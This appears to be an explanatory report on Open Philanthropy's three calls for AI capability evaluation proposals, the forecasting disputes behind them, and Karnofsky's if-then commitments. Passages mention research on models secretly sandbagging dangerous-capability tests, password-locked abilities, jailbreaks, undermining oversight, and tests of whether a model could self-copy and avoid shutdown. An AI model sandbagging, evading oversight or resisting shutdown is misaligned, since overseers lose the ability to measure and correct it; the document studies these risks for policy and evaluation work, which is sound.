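# Why Open Philanthropy funded AI capability evaluations

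## The three calls for proposals and the people behind them

Open Philanthropy was an American philanthropic funder that supported many causes, including research on the risks of artificial intelligence. Between November 2023 and February 2025 it issued three requests for proposals, or calls, which are public invitations to apply for grants on a stated subject. All three were for work on better ways to measure what AI systems can do. Open Philanthropy expected better tests to narrow experts' disagreement about how soon dangerous AI might arrive, and to give companies and governments a reliable basis for their rules.

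Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 because it had gone from working mainly with one large donor to advising several. It issued all three calls under its old name. In its press release on the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014.

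### The vocabulary of the calls

The calls concern large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and above all LLM agents. An agent combines an LLM with a program that carries out the actions the model selects, such as opening a web page or running a command in a terminal. The program returns each result to the model and keeps a history, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Open Philanthropy gave the example of an agent finding a suitable house on the property site Zillow. It also said that while a chatbot can try to advise someone on stealing an identity, a capable agent could carry out every step of the theft.

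A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems. WebArena, for instance, consists of 812 small jobs on websites, such as cancelling a particular order. A capability evaluation is the whole process of measuring what a system can do, including the tasks, tools, test conditions, grading and reporting. Two evaluations can use the same benchmark and still be hard to compare. OpenAI reported that its model o3 scored 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored under 2%. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* of February 2025 notes that OpenAI ran the test itself, had access to the problems, and let o3 use much more computing power.

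A theory of change is the series of steps by which a funder expects a grant to lead to the result it wants. A charity that hands out mosquito nets expects families to hang them, mosquitoes to bite fewer sleepers, and fewer children to die of malaria. If families use the nets for fishing instead, the later steps won't follow, however many nets the charity has delivered.

### What each call paid for

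Ajeya Cotra, who had recently taken charge of Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety research, announced the first two calls on 10 November 2023 in *Two New Requests for Proposals*. The two calls had started as a single draft, as she mentioned in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023).

In its 2023 benchmark call, Open Philanthropy asked for tests of LLM agents on consequential real-world tasks. Applicants had to produce a suite of tasks in which an agent pursues a goal by acting on something outside itself, such as the internet, a virtual machine or human workers, and report how at least one agent scored. Open Philanthropy preferred realistic, weighty tasks with graded scores. It wanted to learn whether and when agents would be able to replace people in large professions, cause deaths in the thousands or damage in the billions of dollars, or greatly speed up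 research, including AI research.

The call was narrow. Open Philanthropy would not fund work on building better agents, question-and-answer tests of a language model on its own, work on models' values or fairness, or useful applications such as tools for doctors. It also excluded tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, because it wanted to know how well an agent performs a task when it does not refuse.

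The companion 2023 call on impacts covered studies of wider effects. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* listed randomised trials, opinion polls, interviews with people who deploy agents, collections of case studies, economic indicators and expert forecasts. One model for a randomised trial was a GitHub study in which access to the company's coding assistant cut the time programmers needed to write a small web server from about two hours to one. Open Philanthropy warned that it would probably reject more of these proposals and take longer over the ones it funded, because it expected them to vary more in how well they served its priorities.

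The 2025 evaluation call had a tighter subject and a broader choice of methods. Its concern was global catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of harm on an enormous scale, for example to billions of lives. Proposals could fall into any of three areas:

- **Harder benchmarks.** These had to test agents, and the funder named the abilities it cared about most: doing AI research, mastering unfamiliar adversarial settings, undermining human oversight, and hacking. An applicant who wanted to test something else had to show why a catastrophe would require it. In 2023 the hardest tasks were to take a competent professional a few hours or more; now they were to take world-class experts days.
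- **The science of evaluation.** Open questions included how far better prompts and tools raise a score, whether a cheap test can predict the result of an expensive one, and whether a developer could secretly tune a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities.
- **Access for outside testers.** Companies guard their most advanced models closely, and the funder expected tighter security to make independent testing harder. Coefficient Giving, which still hosts the call, lists cryptographic proofs and secure hardware among the possible remedies. With these, a company might run an outsider's test and prove the result without handing over the model.

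| | 2023 benchmark call | 2023 impacts call | 2025 evaluation call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued | 10 November 2023 | 10 November 2023 | February 2025 |
| Eligible work | Benchmarks for LLM agents, with baseline scores | Trials, surveys, forecasts and other studies of real-world effects | Agent benchmarks for catastrophic risks; science of evaluation; outside access |
| Main exclusions | Building better agents; tests of bare models; tests of refusals or values; applications | Agent benchmarks (sent to the companion call); building better agents | Benchmarks for systems other than agents; benchmarks with no link to a catastrophic risk |
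| Grant size | $0.3–3 million over 6 months to 2 years | No range on the call's own page | $0.2–5 million |
| Closed | July 2024 | May 2024 | April 2025 |
| Total funded | $25 million | $2 million | None given at closing |

Anyone could apply to any of the three calls, including academics, nonprofits and individuals. Companies could apply too, though in 2023 only for grants restricted to a particular project. The first two calls had no deadline. The third had a deadline of 1 April 2025, and Open Philanthropy posted the closing notice on 14 April.

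Cotra later put the impacts call at $2–3 million, slightly above the official figure. The funder posted no total for the 2025 evaluation call, and its later accounts do not give one. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that technical AI safety grants had risen from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, but he partly credited the rise to a separate call for technical safety research. The $25 million for agent benchmarks was equal to more than half of what the funder gave to all technical AI safety work in 2024, although some of the benchmark money may have gone out in late 2023.

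### Cotra, Karnofsky and the drafters

Cotra joined Open Philanthropy as a research analyst in July 2016, according to her Open Philanthropy biography. For more than six years she wrote long reports, including forecasts of when AI might transform the world, and made no grants. She described her move into grantmaking in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, hundreds of people lost grants that its foundation had promised them, and Cotra made about 50 emergency grants in roughly six weeks. In late 2023 she took over the technical AI safety portfolio, which then had no leader.

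Cotra was dissatisfied with how the funder had chosen projects. She said most earlier decisions had depended on whether a researcher seemed good and cared about AI safety. She wanted a worked-out argument for why a line of research would help, one she could defend against critics both more and less worried than she was. The 2023 benchmark call was her main attempt at this, and she described it as "by far the narrowest and most deeply justified" technical call the funder had issued up to then.

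That history makes the published reasons weaker evidence of what Open Philanthropy thought as an institution. By Cotra's account, the leadership had some scepticism about her approach but let her go ahead without really arguing it out. The 2023 reasoning is therefore largely hers, developed with Max Nadeau and Isabel Juniewicz for the benchmark call and with Juniewicz and Tom Davidson for the impacts call. She was fairly happy with the result, but granted that a sceptic could say she might have funded twice the volume of grants, across ten different areas, with far less effort.

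Cotra began a four-month sabbatical in September 2024, came back to advise on AI strategy, and left in 2025 for METR, a nonprofit that tests how far AI systems can act on their own. She works there on the risk of losing control of advanced AI, according to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*. Catherine Brewer, with Alex Lawsen, had taken over the drafting by the time of the 2025 evaluation call, and they thanked Cotra among several colleagues for discussions.

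Holden Karnofsky wrote none of the three calls but influenced the third. He co-founded GiveWell and then Open Philanthropy, which he helped run through July 2023 (Berger 2024, *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*). He was also Cotra's manager, and she says he created the demand for much of her research on when powerful AI might arrive. On 29 April 2024 he left for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy research institute, but stayed on Open Philanthropy's board for the time being. He joined the AI company Anthropic in January 2025 (LessWrong, *Holden Karnofsky*). His work there includes designing its responsible scaling policy, the published document that links the company's safeguards to its models' capabilities (Berkman Klein Center, *Holden Karnofsky*).

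Karnofsky published his paper on if-then commitments, which are rules that require certain protections once a model has a certain capability, after he had left Open Philanthropy and while he was at Carnegie. The paper came out too late for the 2023 calls to draw on it. The 2025 evaluation call cites it, and takes its list of priority capabilities partly from another of his papers, on the capabilities that should trigger such rules. Karnofsky was working for Anthropic when that call came out.

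The idea was older than the paper. When he left, Karnofsky said his plans at Carnegie would continue more than a year's work on early warning signs and on commitments to have protections ready when those signs appear. In an email to people in the field in late summer 2023, before the first calls for proposals, Cotra named "a regime of precautions gated to capabilities" among the benefits she hoped for.

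### Disclosed conflicts of interest

Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, who in 2023 was executive director of the Alignment Research Center. METR, then called ARC Evals, was a team within that centre. Cotra said that ARC Evals could not apply to the 2023 benchmark call because of the marriage. The call still drew on the organisation's ideas. Open Philanthropy gave METR's task suite as one example of eligible work, pointed applicants to METR's software and task standard, and thanked Christiano for comments on a draft. Some overlap of this kind was hard to avoid because there were so few tests of agents.

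Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, and through her has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, as METR's *Holden Karnofsky* discloses. He was also an unpaid adviser to METR. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), he cited the marriage as one reason to remove any doubt about his part in funding decisions. A reader asked whether his conflict of interest became more alarming once he was trying to influence national policy. He replied that his wife had no immediate plan to sell all her shares, and that selling them would not make him impartial anyway. "I have a significant conflict of interest that isn't going away," he wrote. He also believed that the measures he favoured would, if anything, lower the value of the shares, a judgement outsiders cannot easily check. The conflict affects the argument about company and government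 rules most directly, since such rules would bind Anthropic, among other companies.

### Two routes from a test to a policy

The funder's theory of change has two chains of steps. In the first, it pays researchers to build hard, realistic tests and run current agents on them. Because the tasks resemble real professional work, experts with opposite expectations interpret the scores the same way. High scores make sceptics take rapid change more seriously, low scores reassure those who feared an imminent catastrophe, and the two groups' forecasts for the next few years move closer together. Policymakers can then rely on a scientific consensus to set safety and security requirements that fit the near-term risk, and everyone has some warning if agents are about to outperform people in all areas.

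The second chain also starts with tests, but it does not depend on the forecasts converging. A company or a government writes a rule that names a dangerous capability and the protection required for it. Evaluators test new models for that capability. Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer must put the protection in place or stop training more powerful models until it has.

In 2023 Open Philanthropy set out the first chain at length in the benchmark call. The second appeared more briefly in the slides for a webinar that month, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, where the presenters observed that much regulation and self-regulation already relied on capability evaluations. By 2025 the emphasis had shifted to AI governance, which came first among the reasons in the announcement of the evaluation call, with disagreement about risk second. The call itself gave that disagreement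 as a reason to favour conditional rules, because people with very different expectations for the next ten years can still accept the same rule if they trust the test that triggers it.

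## Why better benchmarks were expected to narrow the dispute over timelines

In 2023, experts expected very different things of the same language models. Some predicted that agents built on LLMs would outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years. Open Philanthropy cited a paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other leading researchers who took that possibility seriously. It also cited Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who held that a system trained on language alone would never come near human intelligence. *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs* described the split more bluntly, contrasting people who expected agents to automate most remote jobs within a few years with people who thought LLMs were a parlour trick.

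Asking experts for dates does little to clarify the dispute, because their answers depend on how the question is worded. Coefficient Giving cites a 2023 survey in which machine-learning experts gave even odds of automating all tasks by 2048, but all occupations only by 2120. Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she ran into a similar problem on a conference panel. About seven of the ten panellists expected AI by 2030 that could do everything humans can, but eight also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. When she pressed them, they described a weaker version of such an AI.

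Both sides could keep their views after seeing the results of 2023's tests, even though test scores ought to be harder to argue about. Most of the tests, such as the multiple-choice exam MMLU, posed self-contained questions, which measure what a chatbot can answer but not whether an agent can complete a project. Some put agents into text adventures or video games, but nobody knew how game scores translated into effects on the economy. Most of the rest gave agents small tasks on websites, and even a perfect score on those would not have shown how close agents were to doing an accountant's job.

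Open Philanthropy's solution was to test agents on work that both sides already considered difficult and important, so that success would persuade sceptics and failure would reassure people who were worried. The reassurance is only temporary, because a low score describes just the models tested so far, whereas a high score remains evidence of what AI can do.

### The three Cs

The 2023 benchmark call listed three properties that a test needs to persuade people in this way: construct validity, consequential tasks and a continuous scale. One of the call's examples illustrates them. Researchers at METR had asked an agent built on GPT-4 to phish a volunteer (trick them into giving up a password). The agent researched its target online and wrote a reasonable email, but the fake web page it built looked unconvincing.

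Construct validity is how closely a test score reflects the real-world ability the test is meant to measure. A multiple-choice quiz on phishing would have little construct validity, because a model could answer every question correctly and still be unable to deceive anyone. The METR task has more, since the agent must carry out the steps a real fraudster would. For the same reason, Open Philanthropy preferred tasks from real professions and held games to a higher standard of proof.

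The hardest tasks also had to be consequential enough that researchers with widely differing views would agree that an agent able to do them could have a massive economic impact or pose massive risks. The call's most extreme example was AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to tell an AI system to make a million dollars. The practical minimum was one task that would take a typical expert in a well-paid profession a few hours.

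A continuous scale lets scores rise gradually as agents improve. METR had marked each task as complete, partially complete or incomplete, although an agent might take hundreds of actions on a difficult one. Open Philanthropy suggested finer measures:

- experts could rate from 0 to 100 how close the agent came;
- a human could step in when the agent got stuck, and the testers could count the interventions;
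- the agent could start from a half-finished task;
- the benchmark could include the smaller jobs separately, such as writing the email or copying a university's login page.

On the last of these, the GPT-4 agent would have earned credit for its email and lost it on the web page. Open Philanthropy admitted it did not know how to guarantee gradual progress. Scores on several language-model benchmarks had recently jumped from under 10% to over 50%, and a test whose scores jump like that gives little warning.

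To get these properties, Open Philanthropy would accept tasks that took hours and cost thousands of dollars to run, results that varied between runs, and human graders instead of automatic ones. It would also accept a suite of ten or twenty tasks, compared with WebArena's 812.

These concessions weaken the argument. In a ten-task suite scored pass or fail, one lucky success moves the result by ten percentage points. Someone also has to judge whether a fake login page would fool a real person, and Cotra acknowledged in 2023 that people can easily dispute such judgements. Sceptics who accept that the tasks are realistic can therefore still reject the grading.

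Some funded projects followed this approach closely. Graham Neubig's group at Carnegie Mellon University received $547,452 in March 2024 for a benchmark of web-based tasks from the work of software engineers, managers and accountants, according to Longterm Wiki's *Carnegie Mellon University*.

### From forecasting to benchmarks

Cotra came to benchmarks after years of forecasting. Her best-known work, a 2020 draft report usually called "biological anchors", estimates when transformative AI will arrive. She defined transformative AI as software that could speed up the growth of the world economy about tenfold, from 2–3% a year to 20–30%, and compared this change to the Industrial Revolution. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she explained that the definition let people discuss what could be very good or very bad about AI without first settling whether it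 would be a single program.

The method turns an amount of computation into a date. In *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander explains that Cotra first estimated how much computation the human brain performs, then how much it would take to train a comparable neural network with the methods of the day. Because nobody knew the right comparison, she used several "anchors". They ranged from about 10^28 FLOP (arithmetic operations), based on the computation a brain performs in one human lifetime, to about 10^41, based on all the animal brains in evolutionary history. According to the research group Epoch AI, she spread 90% of her probability across the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

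The next step was to estimate how fast developers would close the gap, as they spent more, chips became cheaper and better algorithms got more out of each operation. With steady growth the calculation is short:

years to wait = log(computation needed ÷ computation available) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. If transformative AI needs 10^34 FLOP and the effective supply of compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the wait is about 20 years. Cotra's full model gave later dates because it included an eventual slowdown in growth. Its probability of transformative AI was about 10% by 2032, 50% by around 2050 and 60% by 2064. When she announced the *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were very much in flux and did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

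Two years later, she expected transformative AI sooner. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave a 15% chance of it by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She kept the framework but had come to think she had required too much of the AI, because a system that automated most AI research could transform the world quickly even if it could not yet do most other scientific work. She also thought that training on short tasks might be enough to produce such a system, and she counted unexpectedly fast progress on benchmarks as another reason for the earlier dates.

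One reader drew a different conclusion from the same scores, replying that progress on two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, had come from simple techniques combined with enormous computing power. If so, automating the researchers would speed up progress less than Cotra supposed. This disagreement was a small example of the problem that the benchmark call later described.

By 2023 Cotra herself was connecting the calls to forecasting. She pointed out that language models had improved much faster than forecasters expected, and argued that researchers therefore needed much harder tasks for agents, some of them nearly as difficult as automating a whole profession. The link between the 2020 report and the calls is an inference. Both address the same question, whose answer depended on quantities that nobody could observe directly, so a forecaster in her position had good reason to want measurements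 of what agents could do.

Later evidence showed that such a forecast can miss badly. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits the report with anticipating that more computing power would drive AI progress, but calls its date of around the 2050s no longer plausible. He attributes the error mainly to algorithms, which Cotra had expected to become about 30% more efficient each year. The actual gain was closer to 200%. Together with smaller errors, this led her to expect effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. Using the actual rate in the simple calculation above cuts the wait from 20 years to less than 11. Cotra said at the time that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component, and she based her estimate largely on a single paper about image recognition.

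Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected more fundamentally that there was no reason to trust the comparisons with brains and evolution, and he expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander replies that no such change of method has come and that corrected inputs give a date of about 2030. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) defends Yudkowsky's point, arguing that estimating the required computation was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Alexander's correction shows that the model could have produced a good forecast with better inputs, but not that anyone in 2020 could have known which inputs to choose.

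### How quickly benchmarks wear out

A benchmark is saturated when AI systems score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. Scores on MATH, a set of competition math problems, had already risen quickly toward that point. The best models scored about 5% in 2021. Forecasters commissioned that year by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt expected scores of 50% in 2025, but models passed 50% in mid-2022.

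In its 2023 benchmark call, the funder touched on this when it worried about sudden jumps, but it mainly objected that existing tests measured the wrong things. By February 2025 it was also worried that good tests would not last, and it required new benchmarks to resist saturation. Besides the jump on FrontierMath, Coefficient Giving cited GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions on which OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7%. The best earlier model had scored 56%, and experts with PhDs averaged 69.7%.

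Benchmarks funded by the first call were also becoming less useful. On LAB-Bench, which tests skills used in biology research, a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten human experts in two of five categories. Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, still had tasks that took people days. But Open Philanthropy pointed out that Cybench tested only a precursor of catastrophic ability, since it did not require an agent to find the most valuable kind of unknown software flaw.

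Tasks as hard as those Open Philanthropy asked for in 2023 did not stay hard for AI systems for long. In early 2026 Alexander, relying on METR's separate measurements, described AI systems as doing tasks that take humans hours and approaching those that take a day. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes agents completing very large software projects when the results are easy to check. A benchmark whose hardest task takes an expert a few hours leaves little room to measure further improvement in such systems, at least in programming.

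Cotra now expects the cycle to repeat, with models saturating the current benchmarks, researchers writing harder ones, and models saturating those. She told 80,000 Hours that even a perfect score on today's tests would not convince her that a model could take over the world, and that she doubted benchmarks alone would lead anyone to sound the alarm. Hopes for benchmarks were considerably higher in 2023. She would now look for signs such as AI companies making discoveries faster, which she called a very late but very clear signal.

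### Agreement on scores, disagreement on risk

When Open Philanthropy wrote the 2023 call, it had some evidence on whether benchmarks change minds. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 subject experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Participants forecast catastrophic risks, then debated in teams and tried to persuade one another. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reported that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of debate did little to close the gap between the two groups.

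Yet sceptical and worried participants had made the same forecasts for scores on MATH and MMLU. Open Philanthropy concluded that these were the wrong benchmarks. A score that both sides expect cannot settle their disagreement about the danger. But the matching forecasts could also mean that the two sides disagreed about something no near-term test would reveal.

A follow-up study examined that possibility. The institute recruited 22 people, some very concerned about AI and others sceptical, for what it called an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100. One of the strongest was whether evaluators such as METR would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Open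 Philanthropy cited the study, then unpublished, as preliminary evidence that harder and more realistic benchmarks can change people's minds.

The published results were discouraging. The institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reported that the concerned group put the risk at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, and that neither group moved much towards the other. Participants expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow this gap of roughly 20 percentage points by about one point. The groups were much closer when they considered the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity and the concerned group 40%.

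This is a serious problem for the theory behind the calls, but it doesn't refute it. Open Philanthropy wanted agreement about what agents would be able to do in the next few years, which is a smaller goal than agreement about extinction by 2100. The closeness over a thousand years also suggests that much of the dispute is about speed. Still, the purpose of the exercise was to inform safety policy, and people who agree on what agents can do next year may disagree about that policy.

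### Whether views have converged

Cotra tested her approach in person with a prominent sceptic, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. He argues that AI will change the world gradually because systems have to learn from real use in organisations. According to Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University*, Princeton received $863,143 through the 2023 benchmark call for his project to measure how well agents can do AI research. In April 2025, Cotra and Narayanan discussed what evidence would change their minds (*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*).

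Narayanan said he would find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent reliable enough for shopping or planning a wedding, even one too slow and expensive to sell. His view would also shift a good deal if a general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, or if evidence from inside AI companies showed that staff were leaving broad decisions to AI systems. None of these is a benchmark score in the usual sense, and he warned that benchmarks alone miss reliability and the consequences of errors. Cotra thought that reliability might come all at once, when models learned to notice and correct their own mistakes.

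By the end, Narayanan and Cotra were fairly clear about where they disagreed. Narayanan held that the effects on the rest of the world would be gradual whatever happened inside AI companies. Cotra feared that companies would apply AI mostly to AI research, so the outside world would see little until very late. An agent benchmark can show that a model can do a piece of research, but their dispute is largely about what happens afterwards.

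Estimates of how much AI will add to economic growth range from 0.3 percentage points a year to growth of 1,000% or more. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that such disputes last because each side has a ready explanation for why the other is wrong. Those who expect slow change have seen many technologies fall short of predictions of a revolution, while those who expect fast change think their opponents cite bottlenecks without checking how much they would slow things down. Either side can easily fit a new benchmark score into its explanation.

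In a 2025 METR trial, AI tools slowed experienced programmers doing real work, even though models were scoring well on coding tests. Cotra did not expect the slowdown to last, but it supported the sceptics' point that benchmarks overestimate performance in messier conditions.

In its 2023 impacts call, Open Philanthropy was especially interested in conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen in the world if AI reached a certain benchmark score. One of its grants funded an expert panel, now called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs with 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and superforecasters. The panelists predict benchmark scores and events such as companies reporting that AI has slowed their hiring. Cotra thinks the most flexible tool available may be to make such predictions, explain how they follow from a larger view and check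 who was right.

By 2026 many forecasters had moved to earlier dates, but the range remained wide. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding was 2029, while his colleague Eli Lifland expected it in the early 2030s. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI would probably surpass the best human experts at all remote computer work in the early 2030s. Redwood Research had expected slightly slower progress in 2026 than in 2025, but it came to expect faster progress after seeing what agents could do on large software projects. Alexander put current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s, with the later dates coming mainly from people who expect present methods to fail.

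Knowing when AI will gain a capability also leaves open how long its effects will take to spread. In their 2025 exchange, Cotra and Narayanan both expected companies to hand more and more of their decisions to AI. Narayanan thought the change would take decades, while Cotra saw a good chance that it would take only a few years. Both supported requiring AI companies to disclose how they use their own systems, and Cotra thought these disclosures could help show whether her fears were justified.

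## Why company and government rules were expected to need capability tests

Holden Karnofsky argued for if-then commitments in a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. His main example is a model that could advise a novice on making a chemical or biological weapon. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and very few of those would want to. A model that could replace an expert adviser would give that expertise to anyone who could use the model. Karnofsky calls a capability that triggers the commitment a tripwire. The model in his example reaches the tripwire if its advice would give a malicious person with no relevant experience a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%.

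The developer of such a model could offer it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. It would also have to guard the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so well that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. Anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Neither protection was easy in 2024, when users could still "jailbreak" models, or talk them out of their restrictions. A developer that could not provide both was not to release the model or even store it.

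A company that waits for clear proof of danger may already have a dangerous model on its servers. Karnofsky therefore recommended a safety buffer, so that protections become compulsory once tests suggest that the tripwire is near. He thought that in practice the developer would probably have to pause development at the first warning signs.

Karnofsky expected this rule to appeal to people with opposite timelines. Those who think the capability is imminent would expect strong protections soon, while those who think it is very distant would expect companies to need little more than testing for now. But a test can miss the capability because the testers prompted the model badly, which would leave the worried side without protection. It can also give a false alarm because the model memorised similar tasks during training, and the sceptics would then have to accept protections they consider pointless.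 Karnofsky conceded that it would probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous capability completely. People who think the risk is huge and imminent might therefore find the whole framework too lax.

### From an ideal experiment to a quiz

Karnofsky described a range of possible tests for the weapons tripwire, from the most informative to the most practical:

1. **The ideal experiment.** Researchers would ask capable novices to make and release a weapon, give some of them the model, and compare their success with that of a control group. Nobody could run this experiment, because it would involve real weapons.
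2. **A safe substitute.** Volunteers would attempt harmless laboratory tasks about as difficult as the hardest parts of the real project. This would still be slow and expensive.
3. **A human playing the AI.** An expert would advise novices by chat while a control group worked without help. The results would not measure any particular model, but they would show where advice matters most, and researchers could turn the conversations into quick automated tests.
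4. **Question sets.** The model would answer questions about chemistry or biology, or help a person answer them.

Most evaluations in 2024 were of the last kind. A low score could provide reassurance, because answering questions is much easier than guiding a novice through a long project, and a model that can't answer the questions will almost certainly fail as a guide. But a model that answers well may or may not be dangerous.

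Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, warned that as models improved, easy tests would offer neither reassurance nor clear signs of danger. He proposed preparing "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could in principle run within a year or so. In the weapons test, the model would have to guide an amateur through an entire safe task as difficult as making the weapon. In the hacking test, specialists like those in a mid-level state programme would use the model to attack consenting organisations and try to match what the top intelligence services have achieved.

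A model that passed a limit eval might still be harmless in the real world, but developers would no longer have a practical way to find out. Karnofsky argued that they should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it. Limit evals would also guide the design of cheaper tests. Any skill that a model needs to pass the limit eval can be the basis of a quick test, and a model that lacks the skill will fail both the quick test and the limit eval.

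The paper proposes six tripwires:

- advising novices on basic chemical or biological weapons;
- helping moderately resourced states develop advanced ones;
- making professional persuasion far more cost-effective;
- raising such states' hacking to the level of the top intelligence services;
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of software flaws;
- automating or greatly accelerating AI research.

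Karnofsky looked for threats with a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but real chance of causing more than $100 billion. He thought the case for the two hacking tripwires was probably weaker than the case for some others, and he offered the list as a starting point for discussion.

### What the 2025 call took from the tripwire paper

In its 2025 call for evaluation proposals, Open Philanthropy asked for tests that could rule risks in as well as out. It defined ruling in a risk as getting a score high enough to be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm. It expected such tests to require harder tasks, determined attempts to get the model's best performance, further testing after release, and close work with specialists in each field.

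The call's priority capabilities overlap with Karnofsky's tripwires on hacking and AI research. Open Philanthropy added success in unfamiliar adversarial settings, which matters most if an AI system escapes human control, and treated persuasion as one of several ways to undermine oversight. It did not list weapons advice, Karnofsky's main example. One reason to test models on AI research was that the results could give early warning about other fields. Experiments in AI research are quick and need little physical work, so models will probably master it before biology or weapons development.

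The funder also wanted a science of predicting capabilities, because a model can improve after testing and any safety buffer has to allow for that. Coefficient Giving cites a case in which fine-tuning, or additional training, improved GPT-4's performance by 26 percentage points. A company with a smaller buffer than that could have exceeded its own capability limit without noticing.

A post promoting the call, *Evals projects I'd like to see, and a call to apply* (2025), compares the evaluations of the time to "model whispering". It suggests an experiment in which researchers hide a model's abilities behind a password and then try various techniques to bring them out without the password. Because the researchers know what the model can do, they can measure how much each technique misses.

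### Anthropic reaches its own threshold

By the end of 2024, governments were using benchmarks from the first call. According to Coefficient Giving, the British and American governments' AI safety institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 with Cybench and LAB-Bench before release. This showed that governments wanted the tests the grants had produced, but not that the scores had affected any decision.

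Anthropic provides better evidence about decisions. It published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023, which grouped protections into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3, in May 2025 because it could no longer make a strong enough case that its models posed a low risk of helping with weapons. The protections included tighter security for the model weights and software that screens requests and answers for dangerous content.

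Anthropic's evidence had become ambiguous in the way Karnofsky predicted. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so those tests no longer supported a strong argument that the risk was low, though they did not show that it was high either. The company also supported an extensive laboratory trial, a test much closer to Karnofsky's ideal, but the results remained ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

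On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped an earlier commitment to pause if the company could not put adequate protections in place. The old policy already let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company kept its existing protections but turned some more demanding ones into recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals.

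Anthropic judges its own progress on those goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it completed one of them in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to have an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as the combined efforts of all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses.

### Karnofsky's reassessment

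Karnofsky led the work on version 3 and had been pushing for the change since February 2025, a month after he joined Anthropic. He says responsible scaling policies originally had three goals: making companies develop protections urgently, trying out practices that regulators could later adopt, and building agreement about the risks.

He called the first goal a partial success, because Anthropic had built stronger defences against jailbreaks for weapons-related uses than it would have without the policy. As for the second goal, some new laws required companies to have a similar policy, but none came close to requiring specific, ambitious protections or a pause. He also saw some success in building agreement about risks, but Anthropic's announcement said that using thresholds to build consensus had largely failed in practice.

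Readers had good reason to think that delaying development was an essential part of if-then commitments. Karnofsky's 2024 definition of an if-then commitment included delaying development if necessary, and Open Philanthropy used pausing as an example of what companies would agree to do. Karnofsky said, however, that a voluntary pause was never a core goal.

Most important for the funder's theory, he now thinks that early proposals for these policies, which he had helped METR develop, overestimated how well capability evaluations would inform the world about AI risks. They relied on there being one clear line, early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments. Instead, he found a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but cannot yet convince others that they are dangerous. He expected Anthropic to be in that zone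 for a long time, and argued that pausing alone would make it look alarmist and benefit competitors.

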